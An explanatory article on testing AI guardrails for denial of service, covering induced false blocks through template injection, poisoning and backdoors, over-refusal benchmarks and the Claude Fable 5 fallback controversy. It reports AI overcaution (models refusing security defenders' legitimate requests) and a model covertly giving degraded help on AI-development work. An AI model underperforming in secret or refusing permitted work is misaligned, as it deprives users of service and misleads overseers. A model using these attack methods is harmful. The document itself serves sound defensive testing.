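# Red-teaming AI safety stacks for denial of service as well as harmful output

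## What an AI safety stack is and how it can deny service

An AI safety stack is the set of parts in an AI system that decide whether a request, an answer or an action may proceed. One part is the main model's own training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. The others are guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that allow or block inputs, outputs or actions. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) uses the word "safeguard" for both trained refusals and guardrails. When a request fails, the user often can't tell which of them stopped it.

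Companies build safety stacks to prevent harm, and mostly test whether they do. In red-teaming, a team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find faults before someone hostile does. Red teams for language models have concentrated on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get harmful output past the safety stack. But any part of the stack that can stop a harmful request can also stop a legitimate one. This reduces the system's availability, which is the share of legitimate tasks it completes correctly and on time. Causing this loss on purpose is called denial of service (DoS). The term comes from computer security, where a familiar example is flooding a web server until ordinary visitors cannot reach it.

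### One request through the stack

Suppose a purchasing clerk gives a company's AI agent a harmless request, to search a supplier's website for a replacement for a broken gas detector and order two. An agent is a language model that can use tools, in this case a web browser and an ordering form.

The clerk's text first goes through an input filter. Guardrails on models in Microsoft's Foundry service can scan at four points: the user's input, the call that an agent is about to make to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The input filter doesn't have to slow anything down. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing model traffic, runs the input check while the model is working and cancels the model's work if the check fails.

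The model comes next and may answer or refuse. A trained refusal arrives as ordinary text with no error code, so the surrounding software cannot reliably distinguish it from an answer.

The model outputs a tool call to open the supplier's page. Before the browser acts, a reasoning guardrail examines the clerk's request, the steps so far and the proposed action. This kind of guardrail is built on a language model that writes an analysis before giving its verdict. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme in which "allow" lets the action run and "block" makes the agent halt or look for another plan. The agent waits for the verdict, so the check adds its full running time to the tool call.

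Such checks are already in everyday use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a second model can review actions in place of the user (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces this as the default on four of its subscription plans. InfoQ (2026) describes a two-stage check in which a fast filter clears most tool calls and only the doubtful ones get a slower analysis.

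The supplier's page now comes back as a tool response. Nobody at the clerk's company wrote that text, but it becomes part of the record that later checks examine. If the agent makes three tool calls (open the page, fill in the form, submit the order) and a guardrail scans at all four of Microsoft's points, it runs one check on the input, two for each tool call and one on the output. Any of these eight checks can end the task.

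*Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats the output filter as the last enforcement point before the user. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, when answers appear on screen as the model writes them, the service by default holds the text in a buffer and releases it in chunks after checking. An asynchronous option sends the text immediately, but the signal to stop can then arrive up to about 1,000 characters late.

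Ordinary program code connects these parts and determines what happens to the user after a verdict. When Microsoft's content filter rejects a prompt, the application receives HTTP error 400, a standard web code for a bad request. When the filter rejects an answer, the application receives a response marked "content_filter", with the text missing or cut short. If the programmer has not planned for either case, the clerk may see a blank screen. Other designs let the agent try again. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail can return corrective feedback, such as the name of a missing field, and allow retries up to a set limit. After that, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

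The same code must also handle a guardrail that gives no verdict because it crashed, returned something unreadable or missed the verdict deadline (the longest time the system may wait for a decision). A fail-open system then lets the request or action proceed, while a fail-closed system stops it. Microsoft's content filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and the response includes an error note to that effect. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter meant to stop programming agents from leaking confidential data, fails closed. It blocks on a timeout (10 seconds by default), a network error, an unreadable reply or an unrecognised verdict.

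*PolicyGuard* justifies this by arguing that a missed leak is irreversible, whereas a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". That argument is reasonable for occasional accidental timeouts, but weaker where someone can cause timeouts at will, because each one becomes a block. Some designs use different rules for different actions. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) fails closed for high-risk actions and can fail open, with logging, for lower-risk ones. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots, fails closed on ordinary missions but can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping motion, so that they remain available if the gate fails.

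### Three kinds of guardrail

Zhou and colleagues divide guardrails into rules, classifiers and reasoning guardrails. The three types differ in their inputs and outputs, and the compute they need varies by several orders of magnitude.

Rules check fixed features of a request or action, such as keywords, tool names, and permissions. They return allow or block, and always give the same result for the same input. They also run quickly. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed its pattern-matching check over 10,000 runs and found a mean of about 0.24 milliseconds. Their weakness is that they don't account for context. A rule that blocks any mention of a toxic gas will also block the clerk who wants to buy a detector for it.

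A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories such as violence or self-harm. It returns a score or severity level, which a threshold turns into a verdict. Llama Guard, a family of open models from Meta, is the usual example. A classifier outputs at most a short label, so the compute it needs depends mainly on the length of the text it reads. Its verdict also depends more on wording than on consequences. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases a whole disk depends on the surrounding text, not on the command being irreversible.

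Operators can easily set a filter's threshold in the wrong direction. Microsoft's guardrails overview, for example, labels the setting that flags content "at low severity and above" as the least restrictive, but its content-filter page labels the same setting, which filters at low, medium and high severity, as the strictest. The content-filter page must be right, because that setting catches the most content. An operator who relied on the overview and chose this setting to reduce false blocks would increase them.

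Reasoning guardrails read more than the other kinds of check, including the user's task, the earlier steps, the text that tools have returned and the proposed action. They then write an analysis and a verdict. They can judge an action in context, which rules and classifiers do poorly, but this requires another run of a language model, often before every action. In the undisturbed baselines that Zhou and colleagues measured, WebGuard, a guardrail for web agents, took 1.28 seconds per step. ShieldAgent, which makes three separate checks on each action of a desktop agent, took 12.4 seconds and wrote about 500 tokens (the word fragments in which language models produce text). The hardware and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with the rule timings, but these guardrails are slower by a factor of thousands. Longer analyses also take more time and computation, and text in the material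 under review can lengthen them.

Real products mix the three. *MAS-Guard* (2026) ran LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail framework, with a classifier that blocks at a score of 0.9, a language model that compares the agent's behaviour with its goal, and pattern rules for code. In that set-up, scanners fail open, meaning that content is let through if a scanner hits an error.

### Two errors and their rates

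A guardrail can err by allowing a harmful item (a false negative) or by stopping a legitimate request, answer or action (a false positive, or false block).

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested one small stack for both harmful output and denial of service. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability of harm, in front of a small language model and blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. They sent 720 prompts that two public test sets label as harmful, and 250 harmless prompts from a set designed to expose excessive caution, such as "What is suicide?"

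| Requests | Stopped | Answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 harmful | 703 | 17 | 17 ÷ 720 = 2.4% wrongly allowed |
| 250 legitimate | 27 | 223 | 27 ÷ 250 = 10.8% wrongly blocked |

Each rate has its own denominator, so a single accuracy figure for all 970 prompts would mostly reflect how many of each kind the testers included. Of the 27 legitimate prompts recorded as stopped, the filter blocked 24 and the other three were counted as refusals by the model. One of those three was an ordinary answer that the keyword detector mistook for a refusal. The count of 17 answered prompts is also uncertain, because "answered" means only that the prompt was neither refused nor blocked. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that six were safe.

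Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more lenient setup that blocks only very high-scoring prompts at the input and reviews the answers to prompts with middling scores. False blocks fell from 27 to 10, but answered harmful prompts rose from 17 to 40.

How much a false-block rate matters depends on what share of the traffic is harmful. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests will stop about ten of them for every harmful request it could catch.

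### What counts as lost service

False blocks are only part of the loss, because availability also requires the work to be correct and on time. The clerk could lose service in any of these ways, or cost a colleague theirs:

- An explicit block: the product search returns an HTTP 400 error because the detector's name includes the name of a gas.
- An "I don't know" that hides a refusal: the supplier's manual states how often to calibrate the sensor, and the assistant replies that it has no information on this.
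- A verdict after the deadline: the guardrail approves the order, but the supplier's checkout page has already expired.
- A degraded answer from a weaker model: a filter stops the main model, a smaller backup takes over, and it recommends a detector for the wrong gas.
- Harm to other users who share the guardrail: a colleague's invoice query waits in a queue behind the check on the clerk's order.

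An explicit block is the easiest of these to count because it leaves a code in the log. A refusal phrased as ignorance is much harder to count. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's detector looks for 14 refusal patterns and for empty replies, and such a detector can record a polite "I have no information" as an answer. A tester has to know that the information was there to catch the refusal.

Late verdicts can escape notice for a different reason, which is that they may be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore require a guardrail to provide both safety and bounded availability. Safety means that it blocks harmful actions and allows harmless ones. Bounded availability means that it reaches a verdict within a predictable budget of time and computation. An attack on availability can succeed even when the guardrail correctly blocks the action.

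A test that sends one request at a time cannot detect harm to other users. Zhou and colleagues built a system in which four worker agents take turns using a single guardrail. One slow check kept the other workers waiting for about two minutes, although nothing was wrong with their own requests.

### Who can cause it

Safety stacks often deny service without an attacker. False blocks that occur without an attack are called over-refusal, and vendors acknowledge them. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its classifier may occasionally block harmless actions. Guardrail crashes and network failures can also happen without an attack.

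Someone with an ordinary account can also disrupt a service by sending requests that take unusually long to process, which may degrade it for everyone else. Earlier DoS research on language models, including the ENGORGIO and CRABS methods that Zhou and colleagues review, assumes that the attacker queries the service directly.

A third party can attack without an account, because agents read web pages, emails, shared documents and code repositories, and whoever writes that material can place text in front of the guardrail. The place where attacker-controlled text enters is called the injection channel. The attacker in Zhou and colleagues' study can publish a page, add a file to a public repository or send a message, but must then wait for an agent to read it. This attacker cannot choose the user's task, see the guardrail's instructions or change its settings, and learns only rough facts such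 as whether a request was slow or timed out. Of the attacker positions in the two DoS studies, this one is the easiest to obtain, since anyone with a website has it.

Zhang and colleagues study a channel closer to the user, the prompt template, which is standard text that an application wraps around each request. Altering the template affects every request the user sends. The result is an induced block, meaning a false block that appears only after an attacker has added text or altered a model. The attacker must either exploit a software flaw that allows changes to the user's files or trick the user into adopting an altered template. An attacker with that much access could shut the program down instead, but Zhang and colleagues argue that false refusals are stealthier. This is plausible, since a user who meets a refusal is more likely to blame an overcautious model than an intruder.

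Attackers in the last position can alter a model or its training data. They include insiders on the development team, outside firms that fine-tune models (train them further for a particular use), and people who offer poisoned datasets for download. Such an attacker can train the model to refuse ordinary requests without touching any user's machine. If the attacker plants a backdoor, the model refuses these requests only when they contain a chosen phrase, so it can pass every availability test that does not include the phrase.

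## How availability testing differs from jailbreak testing

A jailbreak test looks for ways to make the system answer a request it should refuse, while an availability test looks for anything that stops the system from answering one it should answer. Most of the other differences between the two follow from this one.

| Point of comparison | Jailbreak test | Availability test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests, preferably with a known correct result |
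| Error sought | The stack allows something harmful | The stack stops, delays or degrades something legitimate |
| Who suffers | Mostly people outside the conversation | The user who sent the request, and others who share the guardrail |
| Access the attacker needs | Usually an ordinary account | Usually a place in text that the system reads, or influence over a model's training |
| What the judge must decide | Is this output harmful? | Did the user get the right result on time, and would they have got it without the attack? |
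| What counts as success | Harmful output gets through | A request that normally succeeds now fails |

In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning attacks by the system's primary user. In an induced block, the user is the victim, and the attacker may be someone who edited a prompt template earlier. Zhang and colleagues expect the damage to be worst in finance and healthcare, where refused requests can cost money or harm public health.

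Vassilev and colleagues list banning users who appear malicious as one response to direct prompt injection. When an attacker induces a block, however, the suspicious request appears in the log under the victim's account. An operator who banned that account would lock out the victim and complete the attack.

The attacker's access also affects how widely the attack has to work. A jailbreaker writes the whole prompt and can keep rewriting it until one version succeeds. Someone who tampers with a template cannot know what the user will ask, so the added text has to cause a block across many different requests. Testers should therefore use a set of legitimate prompts that covers the range of work users do. Zhang and colleagues consider white-box attackers, who can read the safeguard's parameters, and black-box attackers, who can only send queries and read the replies. White-box access is realistic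 wherever an operator uses an openly published filter such as Llama Guard.

Availability is harder to judge in one respect, because the judge has to know what the right result would have been, while a jailbreak judge can often decide from the request and the output alone. A maths problem has an answer key, a programming task can have automatic tests, and the purchasing clerk's order should leave a record of two detectors of the right model. A request to suggest a name for a newsletter has no answer key, so the judge can check little more than whether the answer is relevant, and a degraded answer may pass.

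The two tests also differ in how much one success matters. If a system gives out dangerous instructions once, its 99 earlier refusals do little to reduce the harm. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find. Denial of service depends more on the rate of refusals. A clerk who meets one odd refusal in a hundred requests will rephrase and carry on, but ninety in a hundred make the assistant useless. Zhang and colleagues accordingly use the term "denial of service" when an attacker consistently triggers rejections for a particular user. Requests that allow no second attempt are an exception, because a single block can cause the full harm.

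### The formal conditions

Zhang and colleagues define the induced block mathematically. They treat the safeguard as a function *f* that reads a request and returns 1 if it detects unsafe content and 0 if it does not. The request has two parts, the user's own prompt *u* and the application's template *t*, and the symbol ⊕ means joining them. The attacker can change the template, which turns *t* into *g*(*t*), or change the safeguard, which turns *f* into *f*′. A safe prompt *u* suffers an induced block when both halves of this condition hold:

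*f*(*u* ⊕ *t*) = 0 and *f*′(*u* ⊕ *g*(*t*)) = 1

An attack succeeds when the safeguard allows the original request but blocks it after the attacker's change. The attacker ideally wants this to happen for every safe prompt in a set. Real attacks succeed on some share of the prompts, and the usual success rate is based on that share.

The formula covers all four attacks that Zhang and colleagues study. White-box and black-box prompt injection change only the template, while poisoned fine-tuning changes only the safeguard. A backdoor attack has to change both, because the template must supply the trigger phrase.

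The same notation works for a jailbreak. Let *h* be a harmful request and *a*(*h*) the attacker's reworded version of it. The jailbreak condition is then:

*f*(*h* ⊕ *t*) = 1 and *f*(*a*(*h*) ⊕ *t*) = 0, and the system's output is harmful

The last clause is necessary because getting past the safeguard doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari found.

The first half of each condition records what happens without the attack. A jailbreak tester can often skip this baseline, since a harmful request that gets an answer without rewording is also a failure, and arguably a worse one. An availability tester needs it to distinguish two cases. If the filter already blocks the clerk's request because it contains the name of a gas, the fault is over-refusal, and the remedy is a better threshold or better training. If the filter blocks the request only after someone has altered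 the template, the operator also has to find out who can write to that file. Running each version only once can still mislead, because a language model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

The formula places no limit on what the attacker adds. Someone could insert a plainly harmful instruction into the template, and a filter that blocked the result would be classifying the combined text correctly. Zhang and colleagues treat this separately, as a matter of stealth. Their attacker prefers added text that is short and has no harmful meaning of its own. The clerk's order fails either way, but the tester needs to know which kind of text caused the block to choose the right repair. If the text was harmless, the filter is wrong, but if it was harmful, the filter classified it correctly, and the better remedy is to keep that text away from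 the user's request or remove it before the check.

The formula also reduces the safeguard to a yes-or-no verdict, so it doesn't cover a correct verdict that arrives after the deadline or a poor answer from a backup model. An availability test has to measure those losses separately.

### Why a jailbreak suite cannot find these failures

Suppose a team tests three filters on 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 legitimate ones. One filter blocks everything, another allows everything, and a selective filter tries to block only the harmful prompts. The team then tests the selective filter again after a simulated attacker has altered the prompt template. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

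| Filter | Harmful prompts stopped | Score on the jailbreak suite | Legitimate prompts stopped | Legitimate prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 100 of 100 | 100% | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Allows everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Selective, normal template | 95 of 100 | 95% | 20 of 1,000 | 98% |
| Selective, altered template | 99 of 100 | 99% | 900 of 1,000 | 10% |

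A team that tested only harmful prompts would rank the useless filter first. It would also record the attack on the selective filter as an improvement, because the share of harmful prompts blocked rises from 95% to 99%, even though the attack stops nearly all legitimate work. If the 900 legitimate prompts the filter blocks after the attack include the 20 it blocked before, the other 880 are induced blocks.

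A suite of 100,000 harmful prompts is no better at finding false blocks than a suite of 100, because only a legitimate request can be falsely blocked. An outage can even raise the security score, since a fail-closed guardrail that crashes halfway through a jailbreak test blocks every remaining prompt.

Real filters can come close to the first row of the table. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studies typed decision models, which choose between fixed options such as allow and block. It reports that a comparison gate built on the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B missed only 0.7% of the prompt injections in one of three screening tasks, but blocked 97.3% to 100% of the benign items across the three.

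A suite of legitimate prompts has the opposite weakness, since it would give the top rank to a filter that allows everything. The team must therefore run both sets of prompts on the same version of the stack with the same settings. Otherwise it could combine a strict configuration's score on harmful prompts with a lenient configuration's score on legitimate ones, and report a result that no single system achieves. Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend measuring all the relevant attributes of any new defence together, because a defence that improves one attribute and worsens another is not clearly an improvement.

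Ready-made test sets mostly cover harmful output. In their overview of public benchmarks, Vassilev and colleagues list six for jailbreaks, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and one, AgentDojo, for attacks in which text returned by a tool hijacks an agent. They list none for attacks that make a safety system block harmless requests.

### What load testing covers

Reliability engineers have long tested availability, and their standard tool is the load test, which sends a system increasing amounts of traffic and records response times and errors. A load test varies the number of requests but does not search for text that changes a verdict, so it can miss requests that the system denies while every server is healthy.

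In the example, the altered template causes the filter to stop 900 of 1,000 legitimate requests, yet the servers are running and the queues are short. Response times may even improve, because the main model doesn't process requests that the input filter stops. An alarm that counts only server faults won't go off, because a filter like Microsoft's returns an HTTP 400 error, which indicates a fault in the request, and a trained refusal has no error code. Adding servers doesn't help, because each new one runs the same filter.

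Reliability engineers could still catch part of this by tracking the share of requests that the filter blocks, which would jump from 2% to 90% of legitimate traffic. They would then have to work out whether the cause was an attack, a bad software update or a real surge in harmful requests. They would also see the jump only after users had begun to lose service, whereas a red team tries to find the weakness beforehand.

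Load tests are the right tool for attacks by volume. The US non-profit MITRE describes one such attack in *Excessive Queries*, an entry in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The attacker automates large numbers of normal or simple queries, which can cause long queues, slow responses and higher bills, and can make the service unavailable to legitimate users. In *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the security non-profit OWASP recommends defences against this, including limits on requests per user, timeouts, caps on queued actions, and designs that keep part of the service running under heavy load. A load test can show whether each of these works, and at what level of traffic a guardrail starts to miss its verdict deadline.

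The test traffic has to pass through the whole safety stack. The clerk's task needed eight guardrail checks, so 100 of these tasks at once would produce 800 checks. A load test aimed directly at the main model would trigger none of them, even though the guardrail could be the first part to fail.

Some availability attacks need very few requests. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* covers request floods, but also inputs designed to make the system do large amounts of useless computation. Ordinary sample prompts are unlikely to reveal a weakness to such inputs, at any volume. To find it, testers need to search over the content of requests, as in a jailbreak test, while measuring timing as a load test does.

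### How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify availability attacks

Security teams often plan their tests from published lists of threats, so they can easily miss an attack that has no entry of its own. The lists from OWASP, MITRE and NIST all include attacks on availability, but mostly ones that exhaust computing power or money.

OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists unbounded consumption sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from a security software company, reports that the entry has risen from tenth place and that its emphasis has moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry. Cost asymmetry means that an attacker can spend almost nothing and make the victim pay for a great deal of computation. The recommended controls include spending caps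 and limits that count tokens as well as requests.

In the 2025 edition, OWASP defines the risk as an application allowing "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. The entry's seven examples and six attack scenarios concern overload, cost and the theft of models or information about them. None involves someone triggering a safety filter so that it blocks legitimate requests. Invicti mentions no such case in its summary of the 2026 entry either, but the summary may not cover everything in the entry.

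An induced block fits poorly under unbounded consumption because the victim sends a normal number of requests and the system may do less work than usual. Classified by cause, the attack belongs under prompt injection (first on the 2026 list) or data and model poisoning (fifth). A team could therefore test those two risks for leaked data and hijacked actions, test unbounded consumption for overload, and never check whether an injection causes false blocks.

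OWASP's new use of incident data may not correct this. According to Invicti, the 2026 ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a practitioner vote and one-quarter to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Those databases include only incidents that someone has recognised and reported. Induced blocks are probably under-reported because their victims are unlikely to suspect an attack.

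MITRE's two ATLAS entries also concern resources, and neither mentions deliberately triggering a safety block. The stated purpose of *Denial of AI Service*, to degrade or shut down a service, is broad enough to include such a block, but the methods in its definition are floods of requests and heavy computation. *Excessive Queries* covers only volume and cost.

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as an attack that disrupts other users' "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. Attacks that induce a block or slow down a guardrail meet this definition. Jailbreaks are in a separate category, misuse enablement, where the attacker tries to get round restrictions the system's owner has set. The taxonomy also lists prompt injection and data poisoning as ways to cause a loss of availability, and Zhang and colleagues use both.

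The techniques in NIST's section on indirect prompt injection are narrower. Vassilev and colleagues describe injecting instructions to carry out a time-consuming task before answering, false statements that the model may not use a certain tool, and text that makes the model format its output so badly that later steps fail or the user receives an empty reply. The false ban on a tool is closest to an induced block because the user loses a function that should be available, but the section does not mention an attacker causing a safety filter to block something it should allow.

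The difference affects which defences are likely to work. All three of NIST's techniques depend on the model obeying an instruction in the injected text. Vassilev and colleagues list defences against this, such as filtering instructions out of third-party material or telling the model to disregard them. A classifier, however, can block a request merely because the added words resemble unsafe content, even if they contain no instruction. Training the main model to ignore injected commands would not change that classifier's decision.

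NIST's taxonomy covers adversarial attacks, so it also leaves out failures that occur without an attacker. If the filter stops the clerk's order for a gas detector because someone tampered with the template, the event meets NIST's definition of an availability breakdown. The same event falls outside the taxonomy if an ordinary design flaw caused it, even though the clerk still has no gas detector.

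## False blocks without an attacker

Testers should measure over-refusal before they test with an attacker, so that they can tell which refusals the attacker caused. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 43.8% for student security teams' requests for help with securing a server, with no attacker involved. Suppose a tester adds some text to similar requests and the model refuses half of them. If the tester's model has the same baseline, the added text explains only about six of the fifty percentage points.

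A baseline also shows which words and topics trigger a filter. If a filter blocks a question about the antidote to a poison but allows one about treating a broken leg, the name of the poison probably triggered the block. The tester can then check whether an outsider could insert such words into text the filter checks.

### How benchmarks collect harmless prompts that look harmful

These weak points show up slowly in ordinary requests. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in 500 makes only about 20 errors in 10,000, and those errors may have little in common. Benchmark builders therefore collect harmless prompts that look harmful.

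XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten groups. Prompts in one group use words with a harmless second meaning, as when a programmer asks how to kill a computer process. Prompts in other groups ask for definitions, mention historical violence or ask about the private lives of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts use similar wording to ask for something harmful, so that a model that answers everything does not look perfect. XSTest classifies responses as full answers, full refusals or partial refusals.

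OR-Bench, from 2024, is much larger because language models wrote it. A model produced harmful prompts, then rewrote them as harmless requests that kept some of the alarming vocabulary. Several other models voted on each result and discarded those they judged harmful. This left about 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of roughly 1,000. The main score is the share of these prompts that a model refuses. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts as a check. Because models did most of the sorting, some prompts labelled harmless may be questionable, and a filter can lose marks for a reasonable block.

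FalseReject, from 2025, contains about 16,000 prompts in 44 safety-related categories. Language models with opposing roles write and criticise the prompts until they look risky but have a harmless reading. Human annotators checked a separate test set of about 1,100 prompts. A model's score is how often it helps. Developers can also train models on FalseReject, because it includes sample answers that explain which reading of the request is safe.

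All three benchmarks concentrate on borderline cases. A filter that blocks 10% of XSTest will not necessarily block 10% of a company's traffic, so a test suite needs ordinary requests as well.

### Benchmark scores and ordinary traffic

*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's AAIG group, reports both kinds of figure for the same guardrails. The group's own guardrail, also called PGuard, reads the main model's internal signals while that model runs, so it doesn't need a separate model. The researchers compared several versions of it with other guardrails on XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections they treat as benign traffic. Alpaca is a set of everyday instructions written mostly by a language model, and WildChat is a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The table gives the share of prompts each guardrail blocked.

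| Guardrail | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.82% | 8.72% | 0.55% | 14.98% |
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |
| PGuard-ema on Qwen3-8B | 10.06% | 2.18% | 0.24% | 7.43% |
| PGuard-ema on Qwen3.5-9B | 14.49% | 12.77% | 0.37% | 7.14% |

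The benchmarks predict the WildChat rates poorly. YuFeng-XGuard has the lowest average on XSTest and OR-Bench of all 14 guardrails tested on prompts, but the third-highest rate on WildChat. The two PGuard versions in the table differ by more than a factor of two on the benchmarks (averages of 6.12% and 13.63%) but hardly at all on the traffic sets (3.83% and 3.76%). An operator who chose between them by benchmark score would expect a large difference, but users might not notice one.

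Surprisingly, some filters block real conversations more often than prompts designed to trigger them. One likely reason is that WildChat includes harmful requests, so some of the blocks may be correct if the researchers did not remove every such request. Developers may also have tuned their filters on public benchmarks, which would make the filters perform better there than elsewhere. Alpaca understates false blocks because its tidy instructions are easier for filters to handle than what real users type. An operator can get the most reliable estimate by sampling its own traffic and having people check the blocked requests.

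Guardrails can also falsely block answers more often than prompts. PolyGuard blocked 3.82% of XSTest prompts but 21.75% of the answers to them, and another guardrail, NExT-Guard, blocked 58.40% of the answers. A team that tested these guardrails only on prompts would miss most of their false blocks.

GradSafe's false-block rates on traffic may be low simply because it blocks very little. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that GradSafe let through 63% of jailbreak prompts on average across six types of attack. QGuard let none through, which would put it first in a ranking by jailbreaks alone, but it blocked nearly 100% of harmless prompts. The researchers think QGuard is too cautious because it asks a model several hand-written safety questions about each prompt. They also found notably high false-block rates for two other filters, GradientCuff and Token Highlighter. They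 were testing competitors to their own method, so the original developers might get better results with other settings.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues' own filter, SelfGrader, had a false-block rate of 1.91% across four harmless sets: general instructions, OR-Bench, school mathematics and programming tasks. It asks a model to grade each prompt twice from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is (*m*) and once for how benign it is (*b*). With the default settings, the combined score is:

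*s* = 0.5 × *m* + 0.5 × (100 − *b*)

The filter blocks the prompt if *s* is above 50, which happens when *m* is greater than *b*. Suppose the clerk's order scores 60 for maliciousness because it names a toxic gas, and 90 for benignness because it asks for a safety device. The combined score is 35, so the order goes through. If the filter used only the maliciousness score, it would block the order, because 60 is above 50.

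When the researchers removed the benign grade, false blocks rose from 1.91% to 29.26%, while the share of jailbreak prompts getting through fell only from 2.51% to 1.16%. A filter that checks only for signs of harm will find some in many innocent requests, so it also needs to weigh evidence that a request is benign.

### Do security teams lose service because of their words or their tasks?

Borderline requests are routine in some jobs, such as defending computer networks. Defenders study malicious software, look for weaknesses in their own systems and remove intruders' tools, so they use much the same vocabulary as attackers. Campbell's team at Scale Labs, the research group of the AI company Scale, analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams there defend live systems against professional attackers, so the requests came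 from legitimate defenders working under pressure. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright and answered some others too vaguely to be useful.

| Task | Refused outright |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell calls these refusals a denial of service, but they are over-refusal because nobody caused them on purpose. He attributes them mainly to vocabulary. Requests with attack-like terms such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, and requests for log analysis, which use few such terms, were never refused.

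The task could also explain much of this difference. Suppose a model refuses 30% of malware questions and 5% of log questions, regardless of their wording. If attack-like terms appear in 800 of 1,000 malware questions and 100 of 1,000 log questions, the model refuses 245 of the 900 questions with such terms (27.2%) and 105 of the 1,100 without them (9.5%). The first rate is about 2.9 times the second, even though the terms have no effect on refusals.

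Campbell says the pattern held when the task was clearly defensive, but his post doesn't give the ratio within a single type of task, which would separate the two explanations. The high rate for system hardening also fits the vocabulary theory poorly, since malware analysis probably involves more attack-like terms. The words probably matter, but 2.72 is not a reliable measure of how much. A tester could settle the question by writing two versions of each request that ask for the same help, one with the attack-like terms and one without, and comparing the refusal rates.

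Campbell's team used rewording to test statements of authorisation, such as a student's explanation that the work was for the competition. They expected these statements to reduce refusals, but when they removed them from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The starting figure is puzzling because a model had already refused each of these prompts at least once. If it comes from rerunning the unchanged prompts, the comparison is fair. Otherwise, part of the drop may be due to chance, because refusals vary from run to run.

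A model has good reason to give a claim of authorisation little weight, because an attacker can make the same claim, but the claim should not count against the user. Campbell recommends that systems receive authorisation as a separate signal, not as text in the prompt, so that an operator can verify it.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew would block legitimate work. Separate classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Most biology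 and chemistry requests went to the older model.

This fallback keeps more of the service than a refusal does, and a user with an easy question may lose nothing. The switch matters more to someone who needs the newer model's abilities. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease) without switching to the weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

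The fallback also interfered with independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%. A tester who overlooked the notices would have published the older model's score as Fable 5's.

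A restriction that users were not told about caused more anger. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that when the model detected work on frontier AI development, it still answered but deliberately gave less effective help. Researchers found a paragraph about this in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms of use. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected that he was losing access for his work without being told. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping for itself an ability it denied others.

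Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the restriction visible. For a tester, a hidden reduction in quality is worse than an open block because there is no refusal to count. Anthropic's spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.
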